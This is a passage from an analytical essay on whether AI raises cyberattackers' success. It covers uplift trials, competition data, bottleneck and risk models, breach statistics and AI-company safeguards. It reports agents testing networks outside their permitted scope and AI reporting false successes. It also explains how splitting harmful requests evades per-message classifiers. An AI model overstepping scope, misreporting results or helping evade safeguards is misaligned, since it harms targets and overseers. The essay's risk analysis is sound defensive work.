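*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), a much smaller study, describes a similar experience. An undergraduate who was new to hacking tried competition puzzles with an AI agent, which made it easier to start by giving her an overview and a structure for the work. But she was one of the study's two authors and had about six years of experience running computer systems, so we can infer little from her case about how a complete beginner would do.

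Refusals probably reduced the gains in RAND's trial. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of those, or about one AI user in five, had to follow up at least three times. A gang whose model refused less often might gain more than the trial measured.

### How 18 points can be insignificant

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Whether an 18-point difference meets this threshold depends on how many people took part and how many finished.

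Suppose RAND's trial of 157 people had equal numbers of novices and technical participants, with half of each group given AI. Each of the four resulting groups would have about 40 people. Suppose also that 12 of the 40 novices without AI finished the easiest chain (30%), compared with 19 of the 40 with AI (about 48%). The gap of about 18 points would then be a difference of only seven people.

The standard error measures how much such a gap would typically vary if researchers repeated the trial with new participants:

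standard error = √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 40 + 0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.107, or 10.7 points

The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, extends about 1.96 standard errors each way:

18 ± 1.96 × 10.7 = 18 ± 21, or from −3 to +39 points

The result isn't statistically significant because the range includes zero. But the range also includes a gain of 39 points, which would more than double the share of novices who finish, so the result doesn't show that AI has no effect. If the true effect were exactly 18 points, a trial of this size would find no significant difference about 60% of the time. RAND would need around 110 novices in each group to find one 80% of the time.

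The numbers of finishers here are invented, and the result of the significance test depends on them. If one of the 40 novices without AI had finished and eight of the 40 with AI, the gap would be the same size but statistically significant.

The evidence that novices gained more than technical participants is weaker still. Novices gained 13 points more, but that difference combines the uncertainty of both comparisons. With four groups of 40 and moderate completion rates, its range is about 13 ± 30 points, so the technical participants could easily have gained as much as the novices, or more.

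### The same challenges with agents

The trial's results were already a poor guide to current tools when RAND published them in May 2026. In a follow-up by Sperisen and colleagues a month later, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, solved all the same challenges in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The researchers intervened only when processes stopped responding.

One agent found a system that a different model had already partly broken into and used that progress to save time and money. This may make its result look slightly better than it was, but it also suggests that a firm that only partly cleans up after a break-in makes the next one cheaper.

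The follow-up overturns the practical conclusion that AI can't get a non-expert through the harder chains. It also changes who gains, because almost all of the novices and technical participants had failed those chains. A tool that solves them would raise both groups' success rates from near zero to near 100%, so neither group would gain much more than the other. An expert who could already solve them would only save time.

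But Sperisen and colleagues tested agents, not people. Their claim that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges is an inference from how simple their instructions were. It is probably right for many users. Some beginners might still struggle to install the tool or recognise when it had stopped working, although a chatbot could help with both.

RAND's capture-the-flag challenges also had nobody defending the systems, so an agent could make a hundred noisy attempts and still succeed on the next one. If someone at the bed firm is watching the alerts, the gang could lose its access after the first few attempts. An experienced operator has some idea which actions will attract attention, but the challenges didn't reward that knowledge. Sperisen and colleagues therefore recommend tests with active defenders, though these cost more and the results depend on how good the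 defenders are.

### Experienced testers with and without AI

The best trial of people working with a recent agent, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November. It matched 40 penetration testers into 20 pairs, mainly by experience. One randomly chosen tester in each pair got Claude Code, running the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the other could not use any language model.

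Each tester had eight hours to attack a copy of the same simulated company network. They started with one internet address and a list of what they were allowed to test. Three internal networks sat behind the public-facing systems, and testers could reach them only by breaking in. The network had no hidden text to find as proof of success, as a capture-the-flag challenge does, so testers had to decide what was worth pursuing and prove each security problem they reported.

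Experts checked every claimed finding and scored its severity from one to eight points. The researchers also ran the AI agent once by itself, with the same model and time limit.

| Result | Testers with AI | Testers without AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid findings (average) | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Score (average) | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | 76 |
| Reached internal systems | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
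| Tested outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |
| Out-of-scope actions (total) | 505 | 8 | 73 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the tester with AI had both more findings and a higher score. If AI made no difference, a result at least this lopsided would occur about four times in 10,000. Yu and colleagues could establish an effect with 40 people when RAND couldn't with 157 because the effect was much larger. It also helped that matching removed some of the differences in skill and that a count of findings contains more information than whether someone finished.

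Most participants were experienced. In each group, 13 of the 20 had sustained or extensive experience, and only one was in the lowest category, which still required practical project work. The trial is therefore good evidence that skilled people can gain a lot from an agent, but it provides almost no evidence about novices. The gain cost only about $7.50 per tester in model fees.

Skill still mattered, since the best score came from a tester without AI. Together, the testers without AI made 16 findings that nobody with AI made, including one of critical severity. Using the model also led testers to take similar routes. Of the 13 testers with AI who reached the internal networks, 12 first got in through the same finance application. Two testers without AI got in through a network gateway, which none of those with AI managed to exploit.

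Judging by the logs, the testers seem to have contributed by deciding whether the model kept going and where it looked. When one tester's model reported that it had run out of ways to break in, the tester told it to search more widely, and it got into the internal networks. Another tester accepted a similar report and stopped. A third moved the model from a website system where it had stalled to the finance application, and it got through. The agent working alone stayed with the website system, where it kept making valid findings but never reached anything internal.

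Yu and colleagues conclude that people and AI together can get further than either usually can alone. They have good evidence that testers did better with AI than without it, but much weaker evidence that testers with AI did better than the agent alone, which had only one run. The agent failed to reach the internal networks in that run, but so did seven of the 20 testers with AI. If the agent had the same 65% chance of success as those testers, it would fail in about one run in three.

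The large increase in out-of-scope testing shows that people had less control over their tools than they thought. Four of the testers with AI accounted for 87% of the 505 out-of-scope actions, but most of the others also went out of scope. In one case the model proposed testing a forbidden network, and the tester selected that option. The model treated this as permission and continued even after it identified that the network wasn't on the original list.

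A legitimate tester could breach a contract or break the law this way. A criminal has no permitted scope, but might still not want a tool that accesses systems it wasn't told to target, since each extra system gives defenders another chance to notice the intrusion.

The testers with AI also had more checking to do. Reviewers rejected 25.5% of their claimed findings, compared with about a fifth for the testers without AI. Some reports described an attack as successful when it wasn't, or named the wrong machine. These testers were mostly experienced and still submitted such errors, so a beginner would probably miss more of them.

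### A competition that seems to support both sides

Competitions include many more people than trials, but the participants choose for themselves whether to use AI. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day contest in November 2025. People supervised the agents. There were 36 challenges, and the company compared how many of them the teams solved and how fast:

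| Teams compared | Solve rate with AI, relative to human-only teams | Speed with AI, relative to human-only teams |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

The solve rates seem to show that AI helps weaker teams most, while the speeds seem to show that it helps stronger teams most. Both could be true, because the best teams can already solve most challenges, so AI can do little for them except save time. The top human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the top AI team solved 32.

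The headline of IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) is overstated. Weaker AI teams did worse than elite AI teams, but this doesn't mean they would have done better without AI. AI teams solved 42.6% of the easiest challenges, while human-only teams solved 19.1%.

The data can't really show who gains more, because Hack The Box sorted teams by their final rank, which AI affects. A mediocre team with a very good agent could finish in the top 5%, and its speed would count as evidence of how much AI helps elite teams. To avoid this, the company would have needed to measure each team's skill before the contest.

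The teams that used AI may also have been more motivated or technically skilled to begin with. About 73% of them solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams, many of which may have looked at a few challenges and left. Among teams that solved at least one, the average solve rates were 27% with AI and 16% without, which reduces the AI teams' advantage from 3.2 times to about 1.7 times.

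The 3.2 is also an average of the ratios for individual challenges, which gives hard challenges a lot of influence. Suppose half of the teams on each side solve one challenge, while 5% of AI teams and 1% of human-only teams solve another. The ratios are 1 and 5, so their average is 3, even though the average solve rates are nearly the same, at 27.5% for AI teams and 25.5% for human-only teams.

If Hack The Box took the top 5% of each group, its elite AI category contained only six teams. The company also sells cybersecurity training, and its briefing urges employers to invest in training staff to work with AI. That is a reason to put more weight on the randomised trials, though it doesn't make the company's data wrong.

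### When AI levels skill and when it rewards it

Some of the strongest evidence that AI helps novices catch up comes from reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) gave 24 novices and 24 experts two programs each and let them use AI on one, chosen at random. With AI, novices understood code about twice as fast and matched the experts.

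The experts gained little, and the model sometimes misled them about vulnerabilities. It could summarise a piece of code, identify a known algorithm or suggest clearer names, but this gave the experts knowledge they already had. Basque and colleagues found that the model was less reliable on large or unfamiliar code, where an expert would need help most. They did the study in 2024 and 2025, so a current model might help experts more.

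Yu's testers, by contrast, had to choose between several possible routes through a network. An agent gave them more routes and did much of the work on each, which helps someone who can tell a promising route from a dead end. AI narrows the gap between novices and experts when it supplies what novices lack, but experts gain more when someone still has to direct and check it.

Novices should gain most on tasks that are too hard for them but not for the AI. They can do very easy tasks without help, and they still fail at tasks that are too hard for the model as well. Hack The Box's results roughly fit this pattern. The AI teams' advantage was 2.4 times on the easiest challenges, 3.89 times on medium ones and 2.97 times on hard ones, and three challenges were not solved by any AI team.

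Who gains more can also depend on whether the gain is measured in percentage points or as a multiple. On the easiest challenges, the gap between AI and human-only teams was 23.5 percentage points. At the next level it was only 14.2 points, but the AI teams' advantage was larger as a multiple, because they solved 20.1% of the challenges and human-only teams solved 5.9%. Similarly, if AI raised a novice's chance of success from 1% to 5% and an expert's from 60% to 80%, the novice would become five times as likely to succeed and the expert only a third more likely. But over a hundred attempts, the expert would gain 20 extra successes and the novice only four.

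Who gains more depends partly on the type of tool. A chatbot's user must run each step and understand the result, so a novice can start well and still fail. An agent does more of that work. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a student contest in which teams that used autonomous agents, or combined them with human direction, did better than teams that steered the model throughout. The difference appeared on challenges that required repeated testing. But teams chose their own methods, and the organisers gave bonus points for autonomy, so stronger teams may have been more likely to build agents.

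Sometimes the user may even slow the agent down. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a live contest in which 41 participants gave an AI assistant larger and larger tasks as the event went on. Autonomous agents beat most of the human teams and came second overall. A novice may do best to let the agent work alone on short challenges with a clear goal. Yu's network had no such goal, and the testers' decisions seem to have mattered more there.

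Who gains more depends partly on the date of the model, because a task that requires an expert one year may require only an AI agent the next. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models' success rate on apprentice-level security tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in 2025, when a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time.

UK AISI measures a task's length by the time an expert would need to complete it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this length was 16 minutes, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In a year, this length would grow 2.8-fold if it doubled every eight months, as AISI earlier estimated, and almost sixfold if it doubled every 4.7 months, as AISI later estimated.

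The exact rate is uncertain. AISI had timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest, and only six tasks were eight hours or longer. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can no longer measure the upper limit of its abilities. AISI also limited how much text each model could process, because without the limit the models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a length.

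Models have also improved at longer attacks. On UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. The models started with access to the network and faced no defenders.

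A beginner can also make up for some missing skill by paying to let an agent keep trying. When AISI let models process ten times as much text per attempt, their performance improved by up to 59%, and the person running them needed no technical knowledge to get this gain.

Beginners don't have to wait long for models that run outside any AI company's control. UK AISI found that in June 2026 the downloadable GLM-5.2 performed about as well on the institute's shorter tasks as Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. Opus 4.6 was one of the two models that had solved RAND's challenges.

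Experts are still better at choosing a route, noticing when the model is wrong, staying hidden and keeping the results working. Biasini's unskilled attackers struggled to keep their results working. None of the trials had both novices and experts use a current agent to attack a network with active defenders. I expect the gap between them would be small if the bed firm had left its server unpatched and nobody was watching, and much larger if defenders were watching.

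## Do faster steps lead to more successful attacks?

AI can save attackers hours on writing a phishing email or an exploit without making the whole attack more likely to succeed. An attack takes as long as all its steps combined, and it usually fails if any step fails. According to the bottleneck argument, AI therefore makes little difference until it improves the step that holds attackers back.

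### A five-step example

Suppose the gang's attack on the bed firm has five steps, with the invented figures below. Each chance of success assumes the earlier steps worked.

| Step | Hours of work | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Study the firm | 20 | 90% |
| Prepare the email and malware | 30 | 80% |
| Get into the network | 10 | 20% |
| Reach the database | 30 | 50% |
| Copy the data and collect a ransom | 10 | 50% |

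An attack that gets through all five steps takes 100 hours. The chance of getting that far is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 3.6%.

If AI halves the preparation time, the full attack takes 85 hours instead of 100, but its chance of success is still 3.6%. If AI instead doubles the chance of getting into the network, from 20% to 40%, the chance of the whole attack succeeding also doubles, to 7.2%. The first step already succeeds 90% of the time, so making it certain to succeed would raise the overall chance only to 4%.

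The hours saved still have some value, because the gang can spend them attacking another firm. How much it gains depends on where in the chain the saving comes. Most attempts fail before the later steps, so the average attempt takes only about 59 hours:

20 + (0.9 × 30) + (0.72 × 10) + (0.144 × 30) + (0.072 × 10) ≈ 59

Halving the preparation time cuts the average time per attempt to about 46 hours, so the gang can make 30% more attempts in the same period and expect 30% more successes. Reaching the database also takes 30 hours, but halving that time would yield only 4% more successes because just one attempt in seven gets that far. Most users whose accounts Anthropic banned wanted help with preparation, which seems a sensible choice for attackers with limited time.

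Speed can also improve an attack's chance of success if somebody is watching for intruders. Suppose the bed firm's defenders have a 50% chance of noticing an intruder in any 15-hour period. A 30-hour search for the database would then go unnoticed 25% of the time, and a 15-hour search 50% of the time. If nobody is watching, the faster search only saves time.

### Which steps cost the most?

Rodriguez and colleagues looked for bottlenecks in thirteen real attacks that had caused, or could have caused, exceptional harm, including the Stuxnet sabotage of 2010, the WannaCry worm and the Equifax data breach. Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated how many days of work and how much money it would take to repeat each stage without AI. The researchers priced the work at a salary of $500,000 a year and defined a bottleneck as any stage that needed at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

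| Stage | Average share of the cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation (preparing the malicious file) | 35.9% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19.2% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | 17.6% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 9.8% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8.3% | 4 |
| Command and control | 6.4% | 3 |
| Installation | 3.2% | 2 |

AI is good at the most expensive stages, which is why the researchers worry that it could make the cost of attacks collapse. But if AI did all the weaponisation for free, the average attack would still cost 64% as much as before. To make the average attack ten times cheaper, AI would have to do the first five stages in the table for free.

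These shares describe some of the most ambitious attacks in history and may not apply to a gang that buys its malware. A single case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign, raises the average share for actions on objectives from 11% to 17.6%. The experts also knew that the attacks had worked, so their estimates probably leave out much of the time that attackers lose on dead ends, and a stage with a small share can still be the one where most attacks fail.

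Rodriguez and colleagues suggest tracking these costs the way economists track inflation, by repeatedly pricing a basket of typical attacks. In their only test of a model, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges and succeeded in about 6% of its attempts to exploit flaws. That result is now out of date, because later models are far better at exploiting flaws.

### Modelling the whole chain

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond costs and tries to estimate success. It treats the harm from one type of attack as a product of four factors:

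yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The paper applies this to nine scenarios. In the simplest, an amateur redirects a company's invoice payments. In others, attackers steal data with purchased passwords or sabotage electricity utilities, and a leading state spies on a weapons maker.

In one scenario, which is close to the bed firm's, ransomware groups of about ten people attack companies with 75 to 250 employees by exploiting a flaw in a public-facing web application. The researchers' best guesses for the chance of completing each step without AI range from 50% for running malicious code to 90% for collecting the data. Multiplying the probabilities for all the steps gives a 6.4% chance that an attack succeeds. Ten such groups, each making 200 attempts a year, would succeed about 128 times. At around $0.8 million per victim, the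 harm comes to $102 million a year.

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to imagine attackers whose AI could solve test problems up to a certain difficulty, and to estimate how far this would change each factor. The problems came from Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench, a set of real flaws from bug bounty programmes. The experts gave a best guess and a range, discussed their reasons, and then estimated again.

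The nine experts assessed only the scenario of ransomware attacks on smaller companies. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the answers of five invented experts, and one human expert checked them for implausible values. Most of the paper's results on how much language models help attackers are therefore based on a language model's estimates.

A computer then drew a value for each factor from its estimated range and multiplied the values together. Repeating this many times produced a spread of possible outcomes instead of a single number.

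The paper separates two kinds of uplift. Volume uplift is the increase in the number of attacks. Efficacy uplift concerns only the chance that an attack succeeds:

efficacy uplift = chance of success with AI ÷ chance of success without AI

In the five-step example, doubling the chance of getting into the network gives an efficacy uplift of 2. Halving the preparation time gives an uplift of 1, which means no change, no matter how many extra attacks the gang can make.

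### Dividing the gain among the steps

When AI improves several steps of an attack at once, it isn't obvious how much each step contributes to the gain, because the overall chance of success comes from multiplying the steps' chances together. Murray and colleagues divide the gain using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain fairly. In a simple product like this one, each step's share depends on the logarithm of its own improvement.

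Suppose AI raises the chance of getting in from 60% to 72%, a factor of 1.2, and the chance of running malicious code from 50% to 72%, a factor of 1.44. The chance that the whole ransomware attack succeeds then rises from 6.4% to 11%. Because 1.44 is 1.2 × 1.2, the second improvement equals two gains of 1.2 and the first equals one, so running code accounts for two thirds of the overall improvement and getting in accounts for one third.

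The shares don't indicate how large the total gain is, so a step can account for most of the gain even when the gain is tiny. They also varied a lot between scenarios. The paper's summary lists getting in, running malicious code and doing the final damage as the kinds of step that gained most, and its detailed results add gaining higher privileges and moving between machines. In some scenarios, though, AI seemed to make getting in less likely.

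### What the estimates show

With the AI available in October 2025, the estimated harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in the amateur's invoice fraud. The chance of success also rose in seven, all except data theft with purchased passwords and espionage by a leading state. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios, and attempts per attacker was never the largest factor. If these estimates are right, AI does more than let the same people attack more often.

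The estimated harm fell in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' stated reasoning was that AI might mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. But Murray and colleagues also found that their ranges were often narrower than those in the original estimates without AI, which had allowed for rare, very damaging outcomes. Leaving out those outcomes lowers the average even if AI changes nothing, so the two decreases are weak evidence that AI hinders attackers.

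In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' estimates of an attack's chance of success were on average within 6% of the human experts'. The two groups disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the damage they would do. The human experts expected far larger increases in total harm, sometimes more than ten times as large.

The ranges are also very wide. For ransomware attacks on smaller companies with 2025's AI, the simulated experts' estimates run from about $9 million to $1.7 billion for yearly harm, and from 0.4% to 15% for the chance of success. For an AI that could solve every problem in both test sets, the estimates of yearly harm run from $30 million to $2.9 billion, which largely overlaps with the range for 2025's AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

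Some of the links between test scores and attacks are weak. Neither set of problems measures deception, and the researchers used Cybench to estimate success in ransom negotiations partly because it includes cryptography puzzles. The model also assumes that defences stay the same and mostly treats its factors as independent. If ransomware became twice as profitable, more gangs would probably take it up, and firms would probably spend more on security. The model includes neither reaction, and the two would push the total in opposite directions.

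The human experts also discussed bottlenecks that better code wouldn't remove. Newcomers to ransomware often need an established group to work with, and LockBit, one of the best known, asked applicants for a one-bitcoin deposit. More attacks may also attract more police attention. The experts disagreed about how much speed matters. Some thought that gaining higher privileges faster would help an intruder avoid detection, but automated defences can react so quickly that saving a few hours may make no difference.

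*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar model, which uses networks of linked probabilities to decide how much cyber risk from AI is too much.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers a case in which improving one step could matter enormously. A worm is malware that spreads by itself, so once someone has written a good enough exploit, the rest of the attack needs little labour. A pilot survey asked cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters to suppose that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers write elite exploits. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected yearly damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. These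 are also opinions about a hypothetical, but they fit the bottleneck argument well, since most would-be worm writers lack good enough exploits.

### When agents join the steps

The main objection to the bottleneck argument is that it assumes a person has to connect the steps. A worm connects them without a person by following a fixed program. An AI agent can do this even when the next step depends on the result of the previous one.

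Suppose an agent carries out all five steps against the bed firm and similar companies, while the gang spends one hour per company choosing the target and checking the results. Suppose the agent succeeds in 1.8% of attempts, half the gang's own rate. In 1,000 hours of work by hand, the gang makes about 17 attempts and can expect 0.6 successes. With the agent, it makes 1,000 attempts in the same time and can expect 18 successes. The gang can therefore expect 30 times as many victims, even though the efficacy uplift is only 0.5.

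This calculation assumes that the gang can find 1,000 firms with similar weaknesses and that none of them learns from attacks on the others. It also ignores the fees for using the agent, though these may be small, since an agent solved RAND's challenges cheaply.

Agents can also raise the chance of success because they can keep retrying a failed step. If each attempt to get into a network has a 20% chance of working, five independent attempts have a 67% chance, but in practice attempts are rarely independent. An agent that has misunderstood a server may make the same mistake five times, and each failure gives the firm another chance to notice the attack.

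An espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 and reported that November made this argument concrete. Anthropic attributed the campaign to the Chinese state and calls the group GTG-1002. Guru and colleagues write that the group connected Claude Code to existing open-source security tools and had it run commands, interpret the results and choose what to do next. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

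The group's techniques were ordinary, so Guru and colleagues attribute the danger to how the agent combined reconnaissance, exploitation, movement through networks and theft into one operation.

The campaign is weaker evidence that agents make each attack more likely to succeed. In its original account, Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, but the group targeted about thirty organisations and got into only a small number. Claude also sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its output. AI clearly reduced their labour per target, but there was no similar group working without AI to compare their success rate against.

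The August 2026 attack on print-management software shows more clearly what saving labour can do, since one operator reached 395 organisations. But attackers who want money still have to get somebody to pay, and that last step is a bottleneck.

### What the yearly totals count

If AI were making attacks much more successful, yearly totals of breaches and losses might eventually rise. Several have risen, but each measures something different.

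Verizon's annual breach report has the broadest evidence. The 2026 edition covers more than 31,000 incidents and 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. Verizon collects the data from police forces, forensic firms, insurers, law firms and its own investigators. The incidents occurred between November 2024 and October 2025, before Claude Mythos Preview and the other strongest models of 2026.

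Verizon found that 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw. The share was 20% the year before, according to TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), puts the 31% figure beside a claim that AI has cut the time attackers need to exploit known flaws from months to hours. Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* combines the two in the rest of its headline, "AI Helped Hackers Exploit Vulnerabilities in 31% of Recent Breaches". But the 31% includes all breaches that began with an exploited flaw, whether or not the attackers used AI.

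Slower patching could explain part of the rise. TechTarget reports that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited flaws, down from 38%. The median time to fix one rose from 32 to 43 days, and the median number an organisation had to deal with rose from 11 to 16. Attackers would therefore have found more unpatched flaws even if their tools hadn't changed. AI may have contributed to the backlog, for example by helping people find more flaws, but the figures don't show how much.

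Verizon says in its press release that AI is "fundamentally reshaping the cybersecurity industry". In the full report, however, Verizon (2026) acknowledges that threats may be growing in speed and scale but describes these as old challenges that call for refinement more than upheaval.

Whether attackers became more successful also depends on whether success means a working attack or a paid ransom. Ransomware was involved in 48% of the breaches Verizon analyzed, up from 44%, but 69% of victims didn't pay, and the median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875. Murray and colleagues similarly assume that about 30% of victims pay. Since they put the chance of a technically successful attack at 6.4%, only about 2% of attempts would earn a ransom. Better malware can raise the chance of technical success without making victims more likely to pay, particularly if they have good backups.

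CrowdStrike reported an 89% increase in attacks by AI-enabled attackers. This could mean that those attackers attacked more often, or that CrowdStrike discovered that more of the groups it already tracked use AI. The figure also doesn't measure the share of attempts that succeeded.

Figures for losses are less directly connected to AI. IBM's yearly study, which ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* summarises, covers 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Because every organisation in the study had a breach, the average cost per breach can rise even if attackers succeed less often. It also depends on legal fees, lost business and repair costs. The FBI's annual total is the sum of the losses that victims of internet crime report. Much of that money is lost to investment fraud and other scams that don't involve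 breaking into a computer, and many victims never report their losses.

### Official assessments

Government bodies and expert panels combine such figures with intelligence and test results, so their conclusions are judgements. In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expected that by 2027 AI would make parts of intrusions more effective and efficient, and that attacks would become more frequent as a result. It thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before then and that skilled people would still be needed.

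The International AI Safety Report took a similar view in February 2026. It judged that AI couldn't reliably carry out long attack sequences without people, but the August campaign and Claude Mythos Preview's results on UK AISI's simulated attack have since made that judgement out of date. Its statement that no fully autonomous attack was known has held up better.

Both assessments predicted that AI would speed up parts of an attack before it could replace the people running it. That was reasonable at the time, but the gap between those two abilities closed faster than either assessment suggested.

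### Which comparison would isolate AI's effect?

A rising total could reflect more attackers, slower patching, better reporting or a change in the most profitable type of crime. The total could also fall while AI makes attacks more successful, if defenders are improving faster. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would need to know how often similar attackers succeed against similar targets over the same period, with and without AI. They would also have to count failed attacks, which attackers rarely publicise and victims often don't notice.

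Suppose, with invented figures, that gangs using AI succeeded in 4% of their attempts one year and 7% the next, while similar gangs without AI went from 4% to 6%. Two of the three extra points probably came from something other than AI, such as an unusually bad year for software flaws. Only the remaining point would be a plausible estimate of AI's effect, and it would be too high if the gangs that adopted AI were already improving faster than the others.

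AI providers know which accounts asked for help, and companies that respond to breaches know which attacks worked, so matching their records would provide part of the data for such a comparison.

Randomised trials avoid the bias that can arise when people choose for themselves whether to use AI. In the trial with 40 penetration testers, 13 of the 20 with an agent reached the simulated company's internal systems, compared with three of the 20 without one. The success rate was about 4.3 times as high with an agent, a ratio that Murray and colleagues call efficacy uplift. The trial is the most direct measurement available of AI's effect on a chain of steps, but it used one simulated network and mostly experienced testers.

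## How far do refusals, bans and restricted access limit the help?

A company that runs an AI model can block an attacker's request, train the model to refuse it, close the attacker's account, warn other companies, demand identification, or keep its strongest model from the public. How much any of this limits attackers depends on how easily they can get the same help elsewhere.

### What each measure can stop

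Refusals trained into a model mainly stop people who openly ask for something harmful. A model will usually refuse a gang member who asks for ransomware, though refusals were inconsistent in the logs that Talos studied.

Companies therefore add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a conversation as it happens and can block the answer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes those on Claude Fable 5, which the company released to the public in June 2026. They block clearly harmful requests, such as asking for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as asking the model to look for flaws in a program. To let fewer harmful requests through, they also block some that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When the classifiers block a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus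 4.8, usually answers it instead.

Bans come later, once a company has seen enough to act, which can take a while. The hacktivist who attacked European political parties worked for a month and got inside at least 14 organisations, according to Anthropic. One of the suspected ShinyHunters criminals used a victim's stolen access key for about three weeks. A banned attacker can also open another account. But companies can learn what to look for from the records of banned accounts. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic used its study of the 832 banned accounts to update its classifiers. Anthropic is also working on ways to detect behaviour that ATT&CK doesn't list, such as an agent choosing its own next step.

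Sharing intelligence about attackers can help in ways that banning them can't. In the ShinyHunters cases, Anthropic contacted victims, authorities and other companies. A warned victim can change the stolen passwords, and other AI companies can look for the same people on their own systems. Those searches matter because attackers may use different models at different points in their work, as OpenAI wrote in February 2026. It is hard to know how many attacks such warnings prevent.

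### Why single requests are hard to judge

An attacker and a penetration tester may send a model the same request, so an AI company that judges requests one at a time will refuse some legitimate testers and help some attackers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 100 people who ask a model for security help is an attacker and that everyone makes 16 requests. A classifier flags 20% of the attackers' requests and 2% of everyone else's. Among 1,000 users, it flags 32 requests from the 10 attackers and about 317 from the other 990 people. If the company blocks every flagged request, about 10 in 11 blocked requests come from legitimate users, and the attackers still get 80% of what they ask for.

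The company does better by looking at whole accounts. If it acts only when an account has at least three flags, it catches about 65% of the attackers and 0.4% of the others, which is six or seven attackers and about four innocent people. But if an attacker's 16 requests are spread evenly over four accounts that the company can't connect, the chance that any of them reaches three flags is only about 10%. (This assumes that each flag is independent of the others.)

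Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, studied this problem with real models. They created harmful questions that cautious models normally refuse and that weak, unrestricted models can't answer correctly. They could then measure what an attacker gains from the protected model:

misuse uplift = share of harmful tasks completed using the protected model − share completed by the weak model alone

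The most cautious models answered almost none of the questions when asked directly, but they answered nearly half of the harmless-looking parts when researchers split the questions up. These parts were also much harder to detect from single messages than more obvious attempts to get past a refusal. Monitoring each user's requests over time looked promising, but it requires the company to know which requests come from the same user.

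The main results come from only 50 multiple-choice questions about biology. They are good evidence that checking messages one at a time misses a lot, but only weak evidence of how much working attack code someone could get this way.

### Checking who is asking

AI companies now also check the people who use their models for security work. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divides the activities that Claude's classifiers block into two groups. The first group has almost no legitimate use and includes writing ransomware and stealing data in bulk. The second includes exploiting flaws and building attack tools. Defenders also need to do this work, so they can apply to have those blocks lifted.

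Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels since October 2026:

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
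| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

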